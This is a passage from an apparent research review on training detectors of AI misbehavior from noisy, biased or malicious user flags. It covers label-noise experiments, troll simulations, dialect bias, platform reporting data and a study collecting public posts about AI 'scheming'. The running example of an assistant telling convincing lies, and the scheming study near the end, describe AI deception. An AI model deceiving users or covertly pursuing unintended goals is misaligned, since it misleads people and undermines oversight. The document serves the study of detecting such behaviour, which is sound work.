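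These guarantees are less useful when misbehavior is rare. If 1% of conversations are dishonest, a detector that calls everything honest has a mean squared error of only 0.04 on this scale, so a loss of 0.01 is substantial. Random sampling may also miss important cases. Li and Cai show that the remaining error can depend on whether the sample includes each rare kind of case. A random sample of 400 conversations will usually include a few of the convincing lies, which make up 0.8% of the total, but it has a 96% chance of containing no examples of a kind of lie that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

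## Experiments: detectors trained on random, malicious and biased labels

To measure how wrong labels affect a detector, researchers have to know which labels are wrong. The easiest way is to take a carefully labeled dataset and flip some labels at random, as Natarajan, Patrini and their colleagues did to test their corrections. The corrections assume random errors, so these tests are weak evidence of how well they handle the errors people actually make.

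### Do results on flipped labels carry over?

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, studied natural label errors in images from Google image search, which often returns pictures that don't match the search term. For each of 212,588 images, three to five workers judged whether the label was right. The researchers then replaced some of the correct images in two standard datasets with wrongly labeled web images, at ten error levels from 0% to 80%. For comparison, they also randomly flipped labels at the same levels.

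The table shows the average accuracy over the ten levels for networks trained from scratch. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, MentorNet gives less weight to high-loss examples, and Mixup trains on blends of two examples. MentorMix, the paper's method, combines MentorNet and Mixup.

| Method | Mini-ImageNet, flipped labels | Mini-ImageNet, web errors | Stanford Cars, flipped labels | Stanford Cars, web errors |
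|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.3% | 64.9% | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Dropout | 59.3% | 65.7% | 62.8% | 84.1% |
| MentorNet | 61.8% | 65.1% | 56.8% | 78.9% |
| Mixup | 60.7% | 66.0% | 64.2% | 82.5% |
| MentorMix | 70.9% | 67.0% | 67.7% | 83.6% |

Web errors did less damage than random flips, but they were harder to correct. On Mini-ImageNet, MentorMix gained 12.6 points over ordinary training with flipped labels and only 2.1 points with web errors. MentorNet ranked second on Mini-ImageNet with flipped labels, but fourth of these five methods with web errors. On Stanford Cars with web errors, plain dropout beat MentorMix.

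Web errors also weakened the signal used in sample selection, which is that wrong labels have a high loss early in training. With flipped labels, accuracy rose early in training and then fell as the network memorized the wrong labels. The fall was much smaller with web errors, and close to zero on Stanford Cars. If a network learns wrong labels as early as right ones, early loss can't be used to tell them apart.

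False user flags may well do more damage than these web errors. A mislabeled web image tends to resemble the class it is filed under, and it can belong to none of the dataset's classes. A falsely flagged conversation belongs to the opposite class, so it directly trains the detector to treat acceptable behavior as misbehavior.

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected human labeling errors instead. They paid three workers per image to label the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. About 18% of individual labels were wrong, and taking a majority vote reduced this to 9%. For a harder test, they used a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers had made a mistake, which made 40% of the labels wrong.

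Wei and colleagues then built artificial labels that confused each pair of classes exactly as often as the workers had, but without regard to the picture. The two sets therefore differed only in that human errors could depend on the individual image. When they sorted the images of each class into five clusters by appearance, the workers' error patterns differed between clusters far more than chance would explain (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶), which shows that human errors did depend on the image.

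The next table compares accuracy when 40% of the labels are wrong. Wei and colleagues report accuracy for human errors and the gap between that and accuracy for artificial errors. The figures for artificial errors are the sum of the two.

| Method | Artificial errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| Forward correction | 86.9% | 79.8% |
| Peer loss | 86.7% | 82.0% |
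| Co-teaching+ | 85.9% | 83.3% |
| Peer loss with covariances | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| DivideMix | 92.9% | 92.6% |

On artificial errors, all the methods except DivideMix score within about one point of each other, so a developer would have little reason to prefer any of them to ordinary training. On human errors, the same methods' scores span nearly eight points. The covariance method of Zhu and colleagues, designed for errors that depend on the case, scores lowest on artificial errors and second highest on human errors.

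DivideMix leads in both columns, but part of its lead comes from using two networks and blended training images, since it is 2.5 points ahead of ordinary training even with correct labels. Its success here also may not carry over to rare misbehavior. Each class in CIFAR-10 makes up a tenth of the data, whereas dishonest conversations make up a hundredth of the running example, where selecting by loss can discard every correct flag. Human errors are also not always harder to handle than artificial ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap between the two was at most about 1.3 points for any method.

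Of these experiments, the one most similar to user flags used text, and it had the worst results. *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab et al., 2024) used 502,310 product titles from the online marketplace Allegro. Users had listed 15% of these products in the wrong category, and Allegro found the mistakes through customer complaints and checks by its own experts. The researchers trained a language model to predict the category from the title, and repeated the experiment with four kinds of artificial labeling error, also at 15%.

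With correct labels, the model was right 74.9% of the time. Artificial errors lowered this to between 70.8% and 72.0%, and the real errors lowered it to 63.7%. One method, early-learning regularization, gained an average of 1.3 points on the three kinds of artificial error that depended on the class, but only 0.01 points on the real errors. None of the nine methods tested meaningfully improved accuracy, and three lowered it by between 2 and 5 points.

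These errors were probably so damaging because they were predictable. If one person lists a ceiling dome as a pendant lamp, others will make the same mistake with similar products, so a model can learn the mistake as if it were a rule. The test set also contained such products, but with the correct category, so a model that had learned the mistake would get them wrong. The experiment may exaggerate the difference somewhat, since the correctly labeled products were bestsellers and the mislabeled ones were not chosen for popularity.

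Researchers now often include natural errors in their tests. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025), which presents a method for finding wrong labels in text, uses AlleNoise alongside five datasets with 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) also tests errors in labels written by language models, comparing these labels with randomly flipped ones and with labels from 164 expert-written rules.

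One recommendation from Jiang and colleagues, to start from a good pretrained model, applies to natural errors as well as flipped labels. They fine-tuned seven networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet correlated strongly with their accuracy after training on web errors (0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars).

### Trolls among the users

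People who mislabel on purpose are a different problem, because their errors depend on who is labeling as well as on the content. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) simulated such people in a benchmark called SafetyMix. The task was to learn from user labels which chat messages are unsafe, meaning toxic or offensive. In each experiment, half the users were helpers who labeled everything correctly and half were trolls of one type. Each user labeled about ten messages, and the training set had only 200.

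Like confident learning, the researchers' filters compare each label with the prediction of a preliminary model that did not train on that message. There are several ways to use the disagreements:

- **Per-example removal** drops every label that disagrees with the model.
- **Per-user removal** drops all of a user's labels if too many of them disagree.
- **Per-user and per-example removal** drops the worst users entirely, then drops the individual labels of other users that disagree.
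- **Soft removal** gives each label a trust score, the probability that the model assigns to it, and averages this with the trust scores of the user's other labels. Labels with a low combined score are dropped.

For example, suppose the model estimates a 40% chance that a label is right, and soft removal averages this equally with the mean estimate for the same user's other labels. With a threshold of 50%, the label would be kept if the other labels average 90%, because the combined score is 65%. It would be dropped if they average 30%, because the combined score is 35%.

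The table shows the error rate on correctly labeled test messages, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally. With helpers alone, the error was 4%.

| Type of troll | Messages | Labels | No filter | Per-example | Per-user and per-example | All troll data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 80% flipped | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Hard to judge | 80% flipped | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
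| Lazy | Ordinary | 80% random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Mixed | Always "safe" | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Mixed | Always "unsafe" | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | Unsafe and hard to judge | Always "safe" | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

The combined filter was the best or joint best of those tested against every type of troll except the gaslight troll. One suspicious label could be an honest mistake or an error by the model, but neither is likely to explain eight suspicious labels out of ten from the same person. Removing all of a user's labels without checking them individually did much worse, with a 23% error against standard trolls, partly because it also discards the labels that part-time trolls get right.

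Removing users also wastes information. A developer could instead reverse the labels of users who are usually wrong, as the spectral method for rating abusive posts does. If the preliminary model is right 80% of the time, a helper's labels will agree with it 80% of the time and a standard troll's only 32%, a clear difference even over ten labels. If the developer identified all the standard trolls and reversed their labels, the share of wrong labels would fall from 40% to 10%, and the developer would keep every message. Ju and colleagues tried reversing individual labels, but not all of a user's labels at once. Trolls who give every message the same label provide no information even when their labels are reversed, so a developer can only remove them.

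Gaslight trolls submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognize, and label them safe. Every filter that removed or flipped labels made these trolls more harmful. A model trained on ordinary messages tends to classify these messages as safe too, and the per-example filter found only 12% of the trolls' wrong labels. Per-user removal found 63% of them without removing any helpers, but the error still rose to 38%. Ju and colleagues suspect the cause is the combination of subtle messages and one-sided labels.

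Ordinary users can produce the same pattern without malice. They don't flag most of the convincing lies in the running example, so training that treats a missing flag as "honest" labels those lies "good", just as gaslight trolls would. The filters that failed against those trolls are therefore unlikely to recover unreported lies.

A second test used real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta. Crowdworkers judged 527 user messages from 81 conversations, and the researchers used an existing safety classifier to try to identify the bad ones. Averaging each message's score with those of the same user's other messages improved both precision and recall. The result confirms that bad behavior tends to come from the same people, but these users had not labeled anything, so the test did not measure how well false feedback can be filtered.

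The method would be harder to apply to user flags. In SafetyMix, every user labels every message, so the developer gets about ten comparisons per person. At the flag rate in the running example, a user who reads ten conversations submits 0.07 flags on average. Ju and colleagues list missing labels among the cases they did not study. The trolls in their experiments also act independently and don't change tactics in response to the filter.

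### How dialect bias passes from labels to detectors

Well-meaning users can also share a bias. The best-documented case concerns African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among, but not limited to, Black speakers in the United States. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two large collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labeled for toxicity, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other.

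Detectors trained on these labels reproduced the association. The first detector wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. In the second collection, the corresponding rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. These figures probably understate the problem, because they were calculated as if the crowdworkers' labels were correct, which leaves out tweets that the crowdworkers had wrongly called offensive. Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem, since the first detector was right on 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones.

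The bias also carried over to a separate set of tweets, where the detectors were more than twice as likely to label AAE tweets "offensive" or "abusive". Among users who had reported their race, tweets by African American users were 1.5 times as likely as those by white users to be labeled "offensive".

These comparisons assume that tweets in one dialect are not more toxic on average than tweets in another. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tried to check this by comparing tweets that contain the same word. They first trained detectors on five datasets and applied them to samples from 1.1 million tweets in black-aligned language and 14.5 million in white-aligned language. The detectors assigned ten of the eleven negative labels more often to black-aligned tweets, although one of these differences was negligible.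 For example, the detector trained on the group's earlier dataset labeled 17.3% of black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets as offensive.

When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same reclaimed racial slur, most gaps narrowed and a few reversed. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, one detector still predicted hate speech 2.7 times as often for black-aligned tweets. Word choice therefore explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. They had no trusted labels for these tweets, so they could not rule out real differences in content.

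Choosing annotators for their expertise did not prevent racial disparities. Feminist and anti-racism activists had labeled one of the five datasets, and the detector trained on it classified black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

Giving annotators more context made them less likely to label tweets in African American English (AAE) as offensive. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues told some annotators which dialect a tweet seemed to be in and asked others to consider the author's likely race. Without either prompt, 42.5% of the answers about AAE tweets said the tweet could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when annotators knew the dialect and 30.1% when they considered race. Only the prompt about race significantly reduced how often annotators were offended themselves.

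The experiment changed the labels, but the researchers did not train a new detector on them. The lower rates may also partly reflect a wish not to seem prejudiced, as the paper acknowledges. Still, the result suggests an easy precaution for AI flags, which is to show reviewers the context of the system's answer before they decide whether it was harmful.

Annotators' beliefs affect their labels, as does their knowledge. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their views. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57) and slightly more likely to rate posts in African American English (AAE) as racist (0.09). In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive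 and more racist.

White and Black annotators in the first study did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, so a developer who recruits a racially mixed group of reviewers may still get biased labels. A small comparison also suggested that finished products reflect such attitudes. On anti-Black posts, scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

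The 2019 detectors were simple models by current standards, but newer AI systems also treat the dialects differently. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which guide chatbot training by scoring AI outputs on how much people would prefer them. The models' accuracy in predicting human preferences was about 4% lower on African American Language than on White Mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models it tested favored standard English continuations, even when the preceding text was in AAE.

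One cause may be the text that models learn from. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because quality filters remove it disproportionately. These studies concern reward models and text generation, not moderation, but they suggest that a detector built on a current language model could have a dialect bias before it is trained on any flags.

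### Does noise-robust training narrow the gap?

As with the honest refusals in the running example, correcting for the average false-flag rate does not remove a bias against one group's messages.

*An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (Nanda, Gowal and Uesato, 2021) tested several remedies for biased labels on online comments. It used human labels for 46,232 comments and labels from imperfect toxicity models for another 878,620. The model labels exaggerated the human annotators' bias against comments that mention certain identities, such as a religion or sexual orientation. The remedies included loss correction, a separate output for each source of labels, and a final round of training on the human labels alone.

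That final round raised AUC from about 94.3% to 94.9% but did not reduce the bias. To measure bias, the researchers paired non-toxic comments, one that mentioned an identity group and one that did not. An unbiased detector would give the comment that mentioned the group the higher toxicity score half the time. Every detector did so in 67.7% to 68.2% of pairs. The detector trained only on human labels was the least biased, by a very small margin.

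The human labels were biased too, so training on them could not be expected to remove the bias entirely. The model labels were already fairly accurate. Making them slightly more accurate shrank the benefit of the final round from 0.6 points to 0.1, so the size of these effects depends heavily on the data.

Other experiments suggest that robust training can help larger groups more. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) examines calibration, or how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. It tests three training methods, including DivideMix and a robust loss, on images split into a majority group and a minority group that made up 30% of the data. Calibration for the majority held steady at label error rates below 25%, but calibration for the minority was sensitive to label errors even at low rates.

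Methods for protecting minorities can also conflict with methods for handling noise. Some minority-protection methods train a first model, treat the examples it gets wrong as members of a neglected minority, and give those examples more weight in a second round. Noise-robust methods treat such examples as mislabeled. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) shows that when a developer combines the two by using a robust loss in the first round, accuracy for the worst-served group drops sharply as label noise increases. The first model's predictions correctly differ from the wrong labels, so the second round gives more weight to the mislabeled examples, most of which belong to the majority.

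The few correct flags for a rare kind of lie can look exactly like false ones, as they can for a minority group.

### When disagreement is not error

The experiments described so far treat one label as right and the others as wrong. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al.) argues that toxicity has no single correct label, because the same post can offend one reader and not another, and that a majority vote is therefore inadequate. A six-to-four vote and a unanimous vote produce the same label, although the six-to-four split may reflect a real difference in values.

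Even simple images can have more than one correct label. In the CIFAR-100 labels that Wei and colleagues collected, some workers labeled a picture of a man holding a flatfish "man". The official label is "flatfish", so their answer counts as an error in the benchmark.

One alternative is to model annotators separately. The detector processes each case once and then predicts a label for each annotator, or for each group of annotators with similar views. The developer can see who would object to an answer and decide how to weigh their opinions, instead of automatically giving the most weight to whoever supplied the most labels. Sap and colleagues recommend such models and also suggest digital juries, in which the developer chooses whose judgments count.

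Predicting each source's labels separately does not make the labelers' judgments any fairer. Nanda and colleagues tested a detector with a separate output for each source of labels. It had a higher AUC than one that mixed the sources (94.7% against about 94.3%), but about the same bias against identity groups. With user flags, a developer would usually have to model groups of users, because each person submits too few flags to be modeled individually.

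The objection applies to only some cases of dishonesty. People can reasonably disagree about whether leaving out a caveat was misleading, but whether an assistant invented a quotation is a matter of fact. On factual questions, the greater danger may be that annotators agree on the wrong answer. *Human feedback is not gold standard* reports that assertive wording strongly biases people's judgments of factual errors in AI outputs. It also gives preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes outputs more assertive.

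## Platform records: who flags what, and how often they are right

Social media companies have collected flags for much longer than AI developers, so their records are the best evidence of what people report when nobody pays or instructs them. In June 2020, Facebook and Instagram users submitted hundreds of millions of "false news" reports.

### Inside 8,975 reported posts

In *Listen to What They Say*, Etienne and Çelebi (2023) examined what those reports were about. Both work for Meta, which owns the two platforms, and used data from its internal servers. They drew a sample balanced by country, age and gender from 97.4 million reports by users in France, the UK and the US. After dropping deleted posts and posts in other languages, they read and classified the remaining 8,975 themselves.

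| Content of the reported post | Share of sample | Likely reason for the report |
|---|---|---|
| False news, confirmed by fact-checkers | 7% | Correct report |
| A disputable claim, not confirmed as false | 35% | Sincere report |
| A breach of another rule, such as spam or nudity | 20% | Real problem, wrong category |
| Doubtful cases, including some jokes and personal accusations | 3% | Unclear |
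| Opinions, some humor, and posts with no claim at all | 34% | Dislike of the post or its author |

From these classes, Etienne and Çelebi infer four profiles of reporters:

- Some users report posts that they believe are false.
- Others want to annoy the author or express disagreement. They report political opinions, gym selfies and photos of happy couples.
- A third group reports real violations under the wrong heading. This is odd on Instagram, where "false news" was the last of eight options and the others usually fitted better.
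- The rest want moderators to notice a troubling situation, such as a post accusing a named person of assault. When such a post asks readers to report someone, they often report the post itself by mistake.

According to the paper, sincere reports and wrong categories explain 55% of the inaccuracy, but that figure is a share of all the posts. Their share of the 93% of posts that fact-checkers had not confirmed as false is 59%.

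The 35% for sincere reports is probably too high, because whenever a post contained a claim that someone could reasonably dispute, Etienne and Çelebi assumed that the user had reported it for that claim. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a user who thinks an article is false from one who merely dislikes it. The 7% is too low as an estimate of how many posts were false, because fact-checkers had not reviewed every post. The true precision of these flags therefore lies between 7% and about 42%.

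That range applies to posts, and the precision of individual reports may be quite different. On Instagram in the US, there were 83 million reports, an average of about 500 per reported post. Posts with disputable claims drew more reports than irrelevant posts, so a randomly chosen report was probably more accurate than the reports on a randomly chosen post.

Instagram users in France and the US also used the "false news" category differently. They reported similar numbers of distinct posts per 1,000 active users (0.78 and 0.81), but obviously false or questionable claims were 7.3 times as common in the American sample, while spam, scams and fake offers made up 58% of the French one. A detector trained on the French reports would mostly learn to recognize spam and scams.

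Etienne and Çelebi then trained a small classifier to sort Instagram posts using only the number of reports in each of ten categories, such as "spam" and "hate speech". Its F1 score was 0.56 for disputable claims and 0.63 for violations of other rules. The score for violations reached 0.84 in France, but a program that called every French post a violation would score at least 0.73, because spam alone made up 58% of those posts. The test set also had only about 150 posts per country. Still, the result suggests that a developer should keep the categories users choose as separate inputs and not merge them into a single label.

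### Why people flag

*Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024) lists several motives for flagging from earlier research. Some users want the platform to enforce its rules, and others object to a post on social or political grounds. Users may also join a group effort to get a post removed or pursue a vendetta against its author. Online gamers also flag teammates they blame for losing a match.

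Users who want to enforce the rules may not know them. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged a post, most of them from marginalized groups. All 25 relied on their own sense of right and wrong, and few had consulted the platform's guidelines. They first decided that a post was bad, then looked for the closest category. Some also flagged posts because friends asked them to, and one said he might do so "without even checking it". Two flags from such friends reflect only one judgment, like the copied flags in the earlier calculation.

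Users also try to predict what the platform will do. One participant saw a post calling a sexual assault victim a liar and thought it should come down, but didn't flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. Others flagged less after the platform ignored their earlier reports. A company that repeatedly fails to act on one kind of complaint may therefore receive fewer of them and wrongly conclude that the problem has become rarer.

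In a 2016 essay that Zhang and colleagues build on, Crawford and Gillespie described flagging as a "complex interplay between users and platforms, humans and algorithms". A flag depends on the menu options and on what users expect to happen after they flag, as well as on the post.

Shim and Jhaver randomly assigned 2,936 Americans to one of 54 versions of a flagging form. A text box made people feel that they had more say, and displaying the community guidelines made the process seem more transparent. The experiment measured how fair the process felt and did not test whether either change makes flags more accurate.

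### Mass reporting

Several case studies document organized flagging. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Zhao and Chen on fans of Chinese celebrities who openly coordinated reports on the social network Weibo to get critical posts removed. Etienne and Çelebi cite a 2020 investigation by Grossman and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory into a network of Pakistan-based accounts that used mass reporting to silence critics. These cases don't show what share of all flags comes from mass reporting.

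Coordinated flags can also be correct. Taylor Swift's fans reported pornographic deepfakes of her on X because they felt responsible for protecting her, according to another case study that Zhang and colleagues cite. A filter that discarded every sudden burst of reports could have removed their reports too.

In data from Instagram, Etienne and Çelebi found 43 users who had each filed more than 1,000 reports in 90 days. One filed 2,962 reports on 60 posts, or about 49 per post. Eleven of those posts were in the sample, and ten of them made a disputable claim. Another user filed 1,175 reports on 37 posts, and fact-checkers had confirmed eight of the ten sampled posts as false. These two users were good judges, but a developer who counted each report as a separate vote would give them far too much influence. Etienne and Çelebi recommend weighting reports by the user's record, as described earlier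 under trust weighting.

Evidence of false reports against marginalized users is mostly testimony. One of Zhang and colleagues' 25 participants said that hateful people had gotten friends' and colleagues' accounts suspended by reporting them for spam or other made-up reasons. Another described trolls who banded together to get people suspended from online communities. None of the participants admitted to misusing flags. The claims of false reporting are plausible, but the interviewers did not check them against platform records or count false reports.

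Shim and Jhaver cite research showing that Black, LGBTQ and disabled users, among others, face more frequent and more severe moderation. That research measures what platforms did to users, so the disparity could come from false flags, biased reviewers or the rules.

Official data may eventually help, because the European Commission requires online platforms to publish how many users they suspend for misusing their services. However, the consultancy KPMG compared audit reports and found that protection against misuse was among the duties on which auditors gave the most negative opinions.

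### How often notices lead to action

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let anyone notify them of illegal content. Platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organizations that a national regulator has accredited for their expertise. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the first transparency reports in a standard format, which cover the second half of 2025, with a public database where platforms must record each moderation decision.

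| Platform | Actions after ordinary notices: report | Database | Actions after trusted flaggers' notices: report | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 155,213 | 186,213 | 1,116 | 809 |
| Snapchat | 2,961 | 1,755,538 | 407 | 390 |
| TikTok | 95,993 | 59,412 | 120 | 163 |
| X | 388,095 | None | 922 | None |
| YouTube | 418,761 | 210,933 | 84 | 1 |

The two sources differ by a factor of almost 600 for Snapchat, although they should agree. Across all eight platforms studied, the reports list about 1.15 million actions after ordinary notices and about 3,500 after notices from trusted flaggers. Calculating an action rate would also require the number of notices.

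Trusted flaggers are scarce because accreditation is demanding. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, found 46 registered organizations when they began recruiting for interviews in October 2025. Staff at one said the application took more than 200 hours. Regulators can revoke the status of an organization that sends inaccurate notices.

Some trusted flaggers publish their own results. The French organization Point de Contact received 122,317 reports in 2025 and classified 45,086 items as illegal, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026). That is about 37 illegal items per 100 reports, which is only a rough guide to precision because several reports can concern one item and one report can list several. However, the figure is based on specialists' judgment, not just a platform's response.

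Point de Contact sent 29,640 notifications, and platforms and hosting services removed 28,800 items, or 97%, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact Transparency Report 2025*. The removal rate was 99.88% for child protection content but 64% for intimate images shared without consent.

Another French trusted flagger had much less success. e-Enfance (2026) reports removal rates of 43% on Snapchat, 34.5% on YouTube and 30% on Facebook, while nearly three-quarters of the items it reported on X stayed up. The two organizations may report different kinds of content to different companies, and platforms may be more willing to remove some kinds than others, so the gap doesn't show that Point de Contact is more accurate.

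### Why an action rate is not an accuracy rate

A platform can act on a false flag or reject a correct one. The action rate therefore depends on the reviewers as well as the users:

action rate = precision × P(action | correct flag) + (1 − precision) × P(action | false flag).

In the running example, 200 of 695 flags are correct, so precision is 29%. Suppose reviewers act on half of the correct flags and a fifth of the false ones. They then act on 100 correct flags and 99 false ones. The action rate, 199/695, happens to match the precision at 29%, but about half of the actions are mistakes. A developer who used these actions as labels would train the detector on 99 honest conversations marked as dishonest and miss 100 correctly flagged lies.

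Appeals show that platforms make both kinds of error. In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal procedures, and platforms reversed about 30% of them (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*).

Independent reviewers disagreed with platforms even more often. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describes nearly 3,000 cases in which its staff saw the disputed content and judged it by the platform's own rules. They overturned 52% of decisions to remove a post and 63% of decisions to leave one up. When users had reported a post as hate speech and the platform had left it up, the staff sided with the user in 70% of cases (1,006 of 1,433). People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so these figures greatly overstate the error rate for moderation as a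 whole. But they show that a rejected flag is weak evidence that the user was mistaken.

A platform may also act on a flag for a reason unrelated to the accusation. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, separates notices that led it to remove illegal content from those that led it to remove content for breaking its own guidelines. If a user reports a post as defamation and the company removes it as spam, the flag leads to action, but the "defamation" label is still unverified.

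A trusted flagger's reports can also have a high action rate because the platform removes the reported content without much checking. In that case, the removals add little evidence that the reports were correct.

Platforms also publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation, but these can be just as misleading. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for user content, although its recall was only 0.15%.

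### Measuring who stays silent

Records of flags omit problems that nobody reported. City governments face the same difficulty with complaints about fallen trees and broken heating. A neighborhood that sends few complaints may have few problems, or its residents may rarely report them.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separate these explanations by using repeat reports. The first report shows that an incident exists. The researchers then count further reports of the same incident until the city inspects or repairs it, or until a fixed period ends. If different people report independently and at a constant rate,

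reporting rate = number of repeat reports / total time observed after the first reports.

Suppose a city observes ten fallen trees for five days each after the first report and receives 20 more reports in total. The rate is 20/50, or 0.4 reports per tree per day, so a new incident waits 2.5 days on average for its first report. The chance that nobody reports an incident within T days is e^(−rate × T), which is about 14% for five days. The city can use this to estimate how many incidents go unreported without having to search for them.

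Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York City, after removing repeat reports by the same caller. They compared similar incidents in two boroughs:

| Incident | Average delay in Manhattan | Average delay in Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree, high risk | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Problem with roots, sewer or sidewalk | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

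Residents of Queens took about twice as long to report the same kind of problem. Reporting rates were higher in areas with higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger share of white residents. People also reported dangerous and visible problems much sooner than hidden ones, just as users in the running example flag obvious lies more often than convincing ones.

One limit of the method is that, in the fitted model, about two-thirds of incidents could receive only one report, perhaps because some were personal requests to prune or plant a tree. But the researchers did check their estimates using storms, since they knew roughly when storm damage had occurred.

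Complaints about heating and hot water in New York show a different pattern. *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.6 million of them. It used features of each building, such as its age, to estimate whether the building had a problem, and features of the neighborhood to estimate whether residents would report one. People were less likely to complain in areas with higher rents and more likely to complain in areas with a larger share of Black residents. Tenants in expensive buildings may have other ways to get the heating fixed. Who stays silent therefore depends on the problem, so a developer can't apply a correction from one kind of complaint to another.

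Boxer and colleagues assume that the features that predict a problem differ from those that predict a report, which is hard to defend for lies, as explained earlier. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* instead assumes that nearby floods in New York are related, so a flooded street makes flooding on the next street more likely, even if nobody there complains.

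### From posts to AI outputs

Many of these errors should also appear in flags on AI outputs. Users will still pick the wrong category, object to answers they dislike and stop reporting if nothing happens. Filters also affect which cases users can flag. Social Media Today reports that 96.3% of the rule-breaking content TikTok removed in the second half of 2025 came down before any user reported it. If an AI developer's filters block most of the obvious misbehavior, user flags will come from the harder cases that remain. A detector trained only on those flags may perform poorly on the cases the filters catch.

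Flags motivated by personal vendettas should be rarer in private AI chats, which have no human author to annoy or punish, though users may want to punish the company. Mass reporting is harder when each person sees a different answer, but a group can agree to ask the same question and flag the replies. Private chats also usually lack bystanders, who on social media can flag a false post that fooled someone else.

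Liu and colleagues' method could work for public AI outputs, such as a chatbot's replies on a social network, if different readers flag them independently. They warn that it doesn't easily handle private incidents, which would include one person's chat with an AI. But AI systems often give many people nearly the same answer. Suppose an assistant cites the same invented court case to 400 users and 12 of them flag it. Once a reviewer confirms that the case doesn't exist, the developer knows that users reported this error 3% of the time. The developer can measure the reporting rate more directly than a city can, because it knows how many people saw the error. This way of measuring would not work for lies that occur only once.

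People can appeal when a social media platform wrongly removes their posts, and they have done so millions of times. AI developers lack this source of correction. When a user wrongly flags an honest AI answer, nobody has a reason to appeal, so the false label stays in the training data unless the developer checks it.

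## Public complaints about AI behavior

People who catch an AI system misbehaving often post a screenshot, so outside researchers can study these accusations without a developer's help. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) gathered such posts from X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's user or developer did not intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behavior, which is covert or pursues unintended goals but not both, as when an agent openly ignores an instruction.

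### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

| Stage | Method | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Search terms | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening | Inexpensive language model | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 | 895 credible posts |
| Merging duplicates | Software and manual review | 698 incidents |

The collected posts all mentioned AI, contained a word that suggested scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The screening model removed clearly unrelated posts, such as marketing, and had instructions to keep borderline ones. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model from Anthropic, then read the remaining posts with their images and scored each from 0 to 9.

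| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Irrelevant, or clearly an ordinary error or deliberate misuse | Excluded |
| 2 | A claim without evidence | Excluded |
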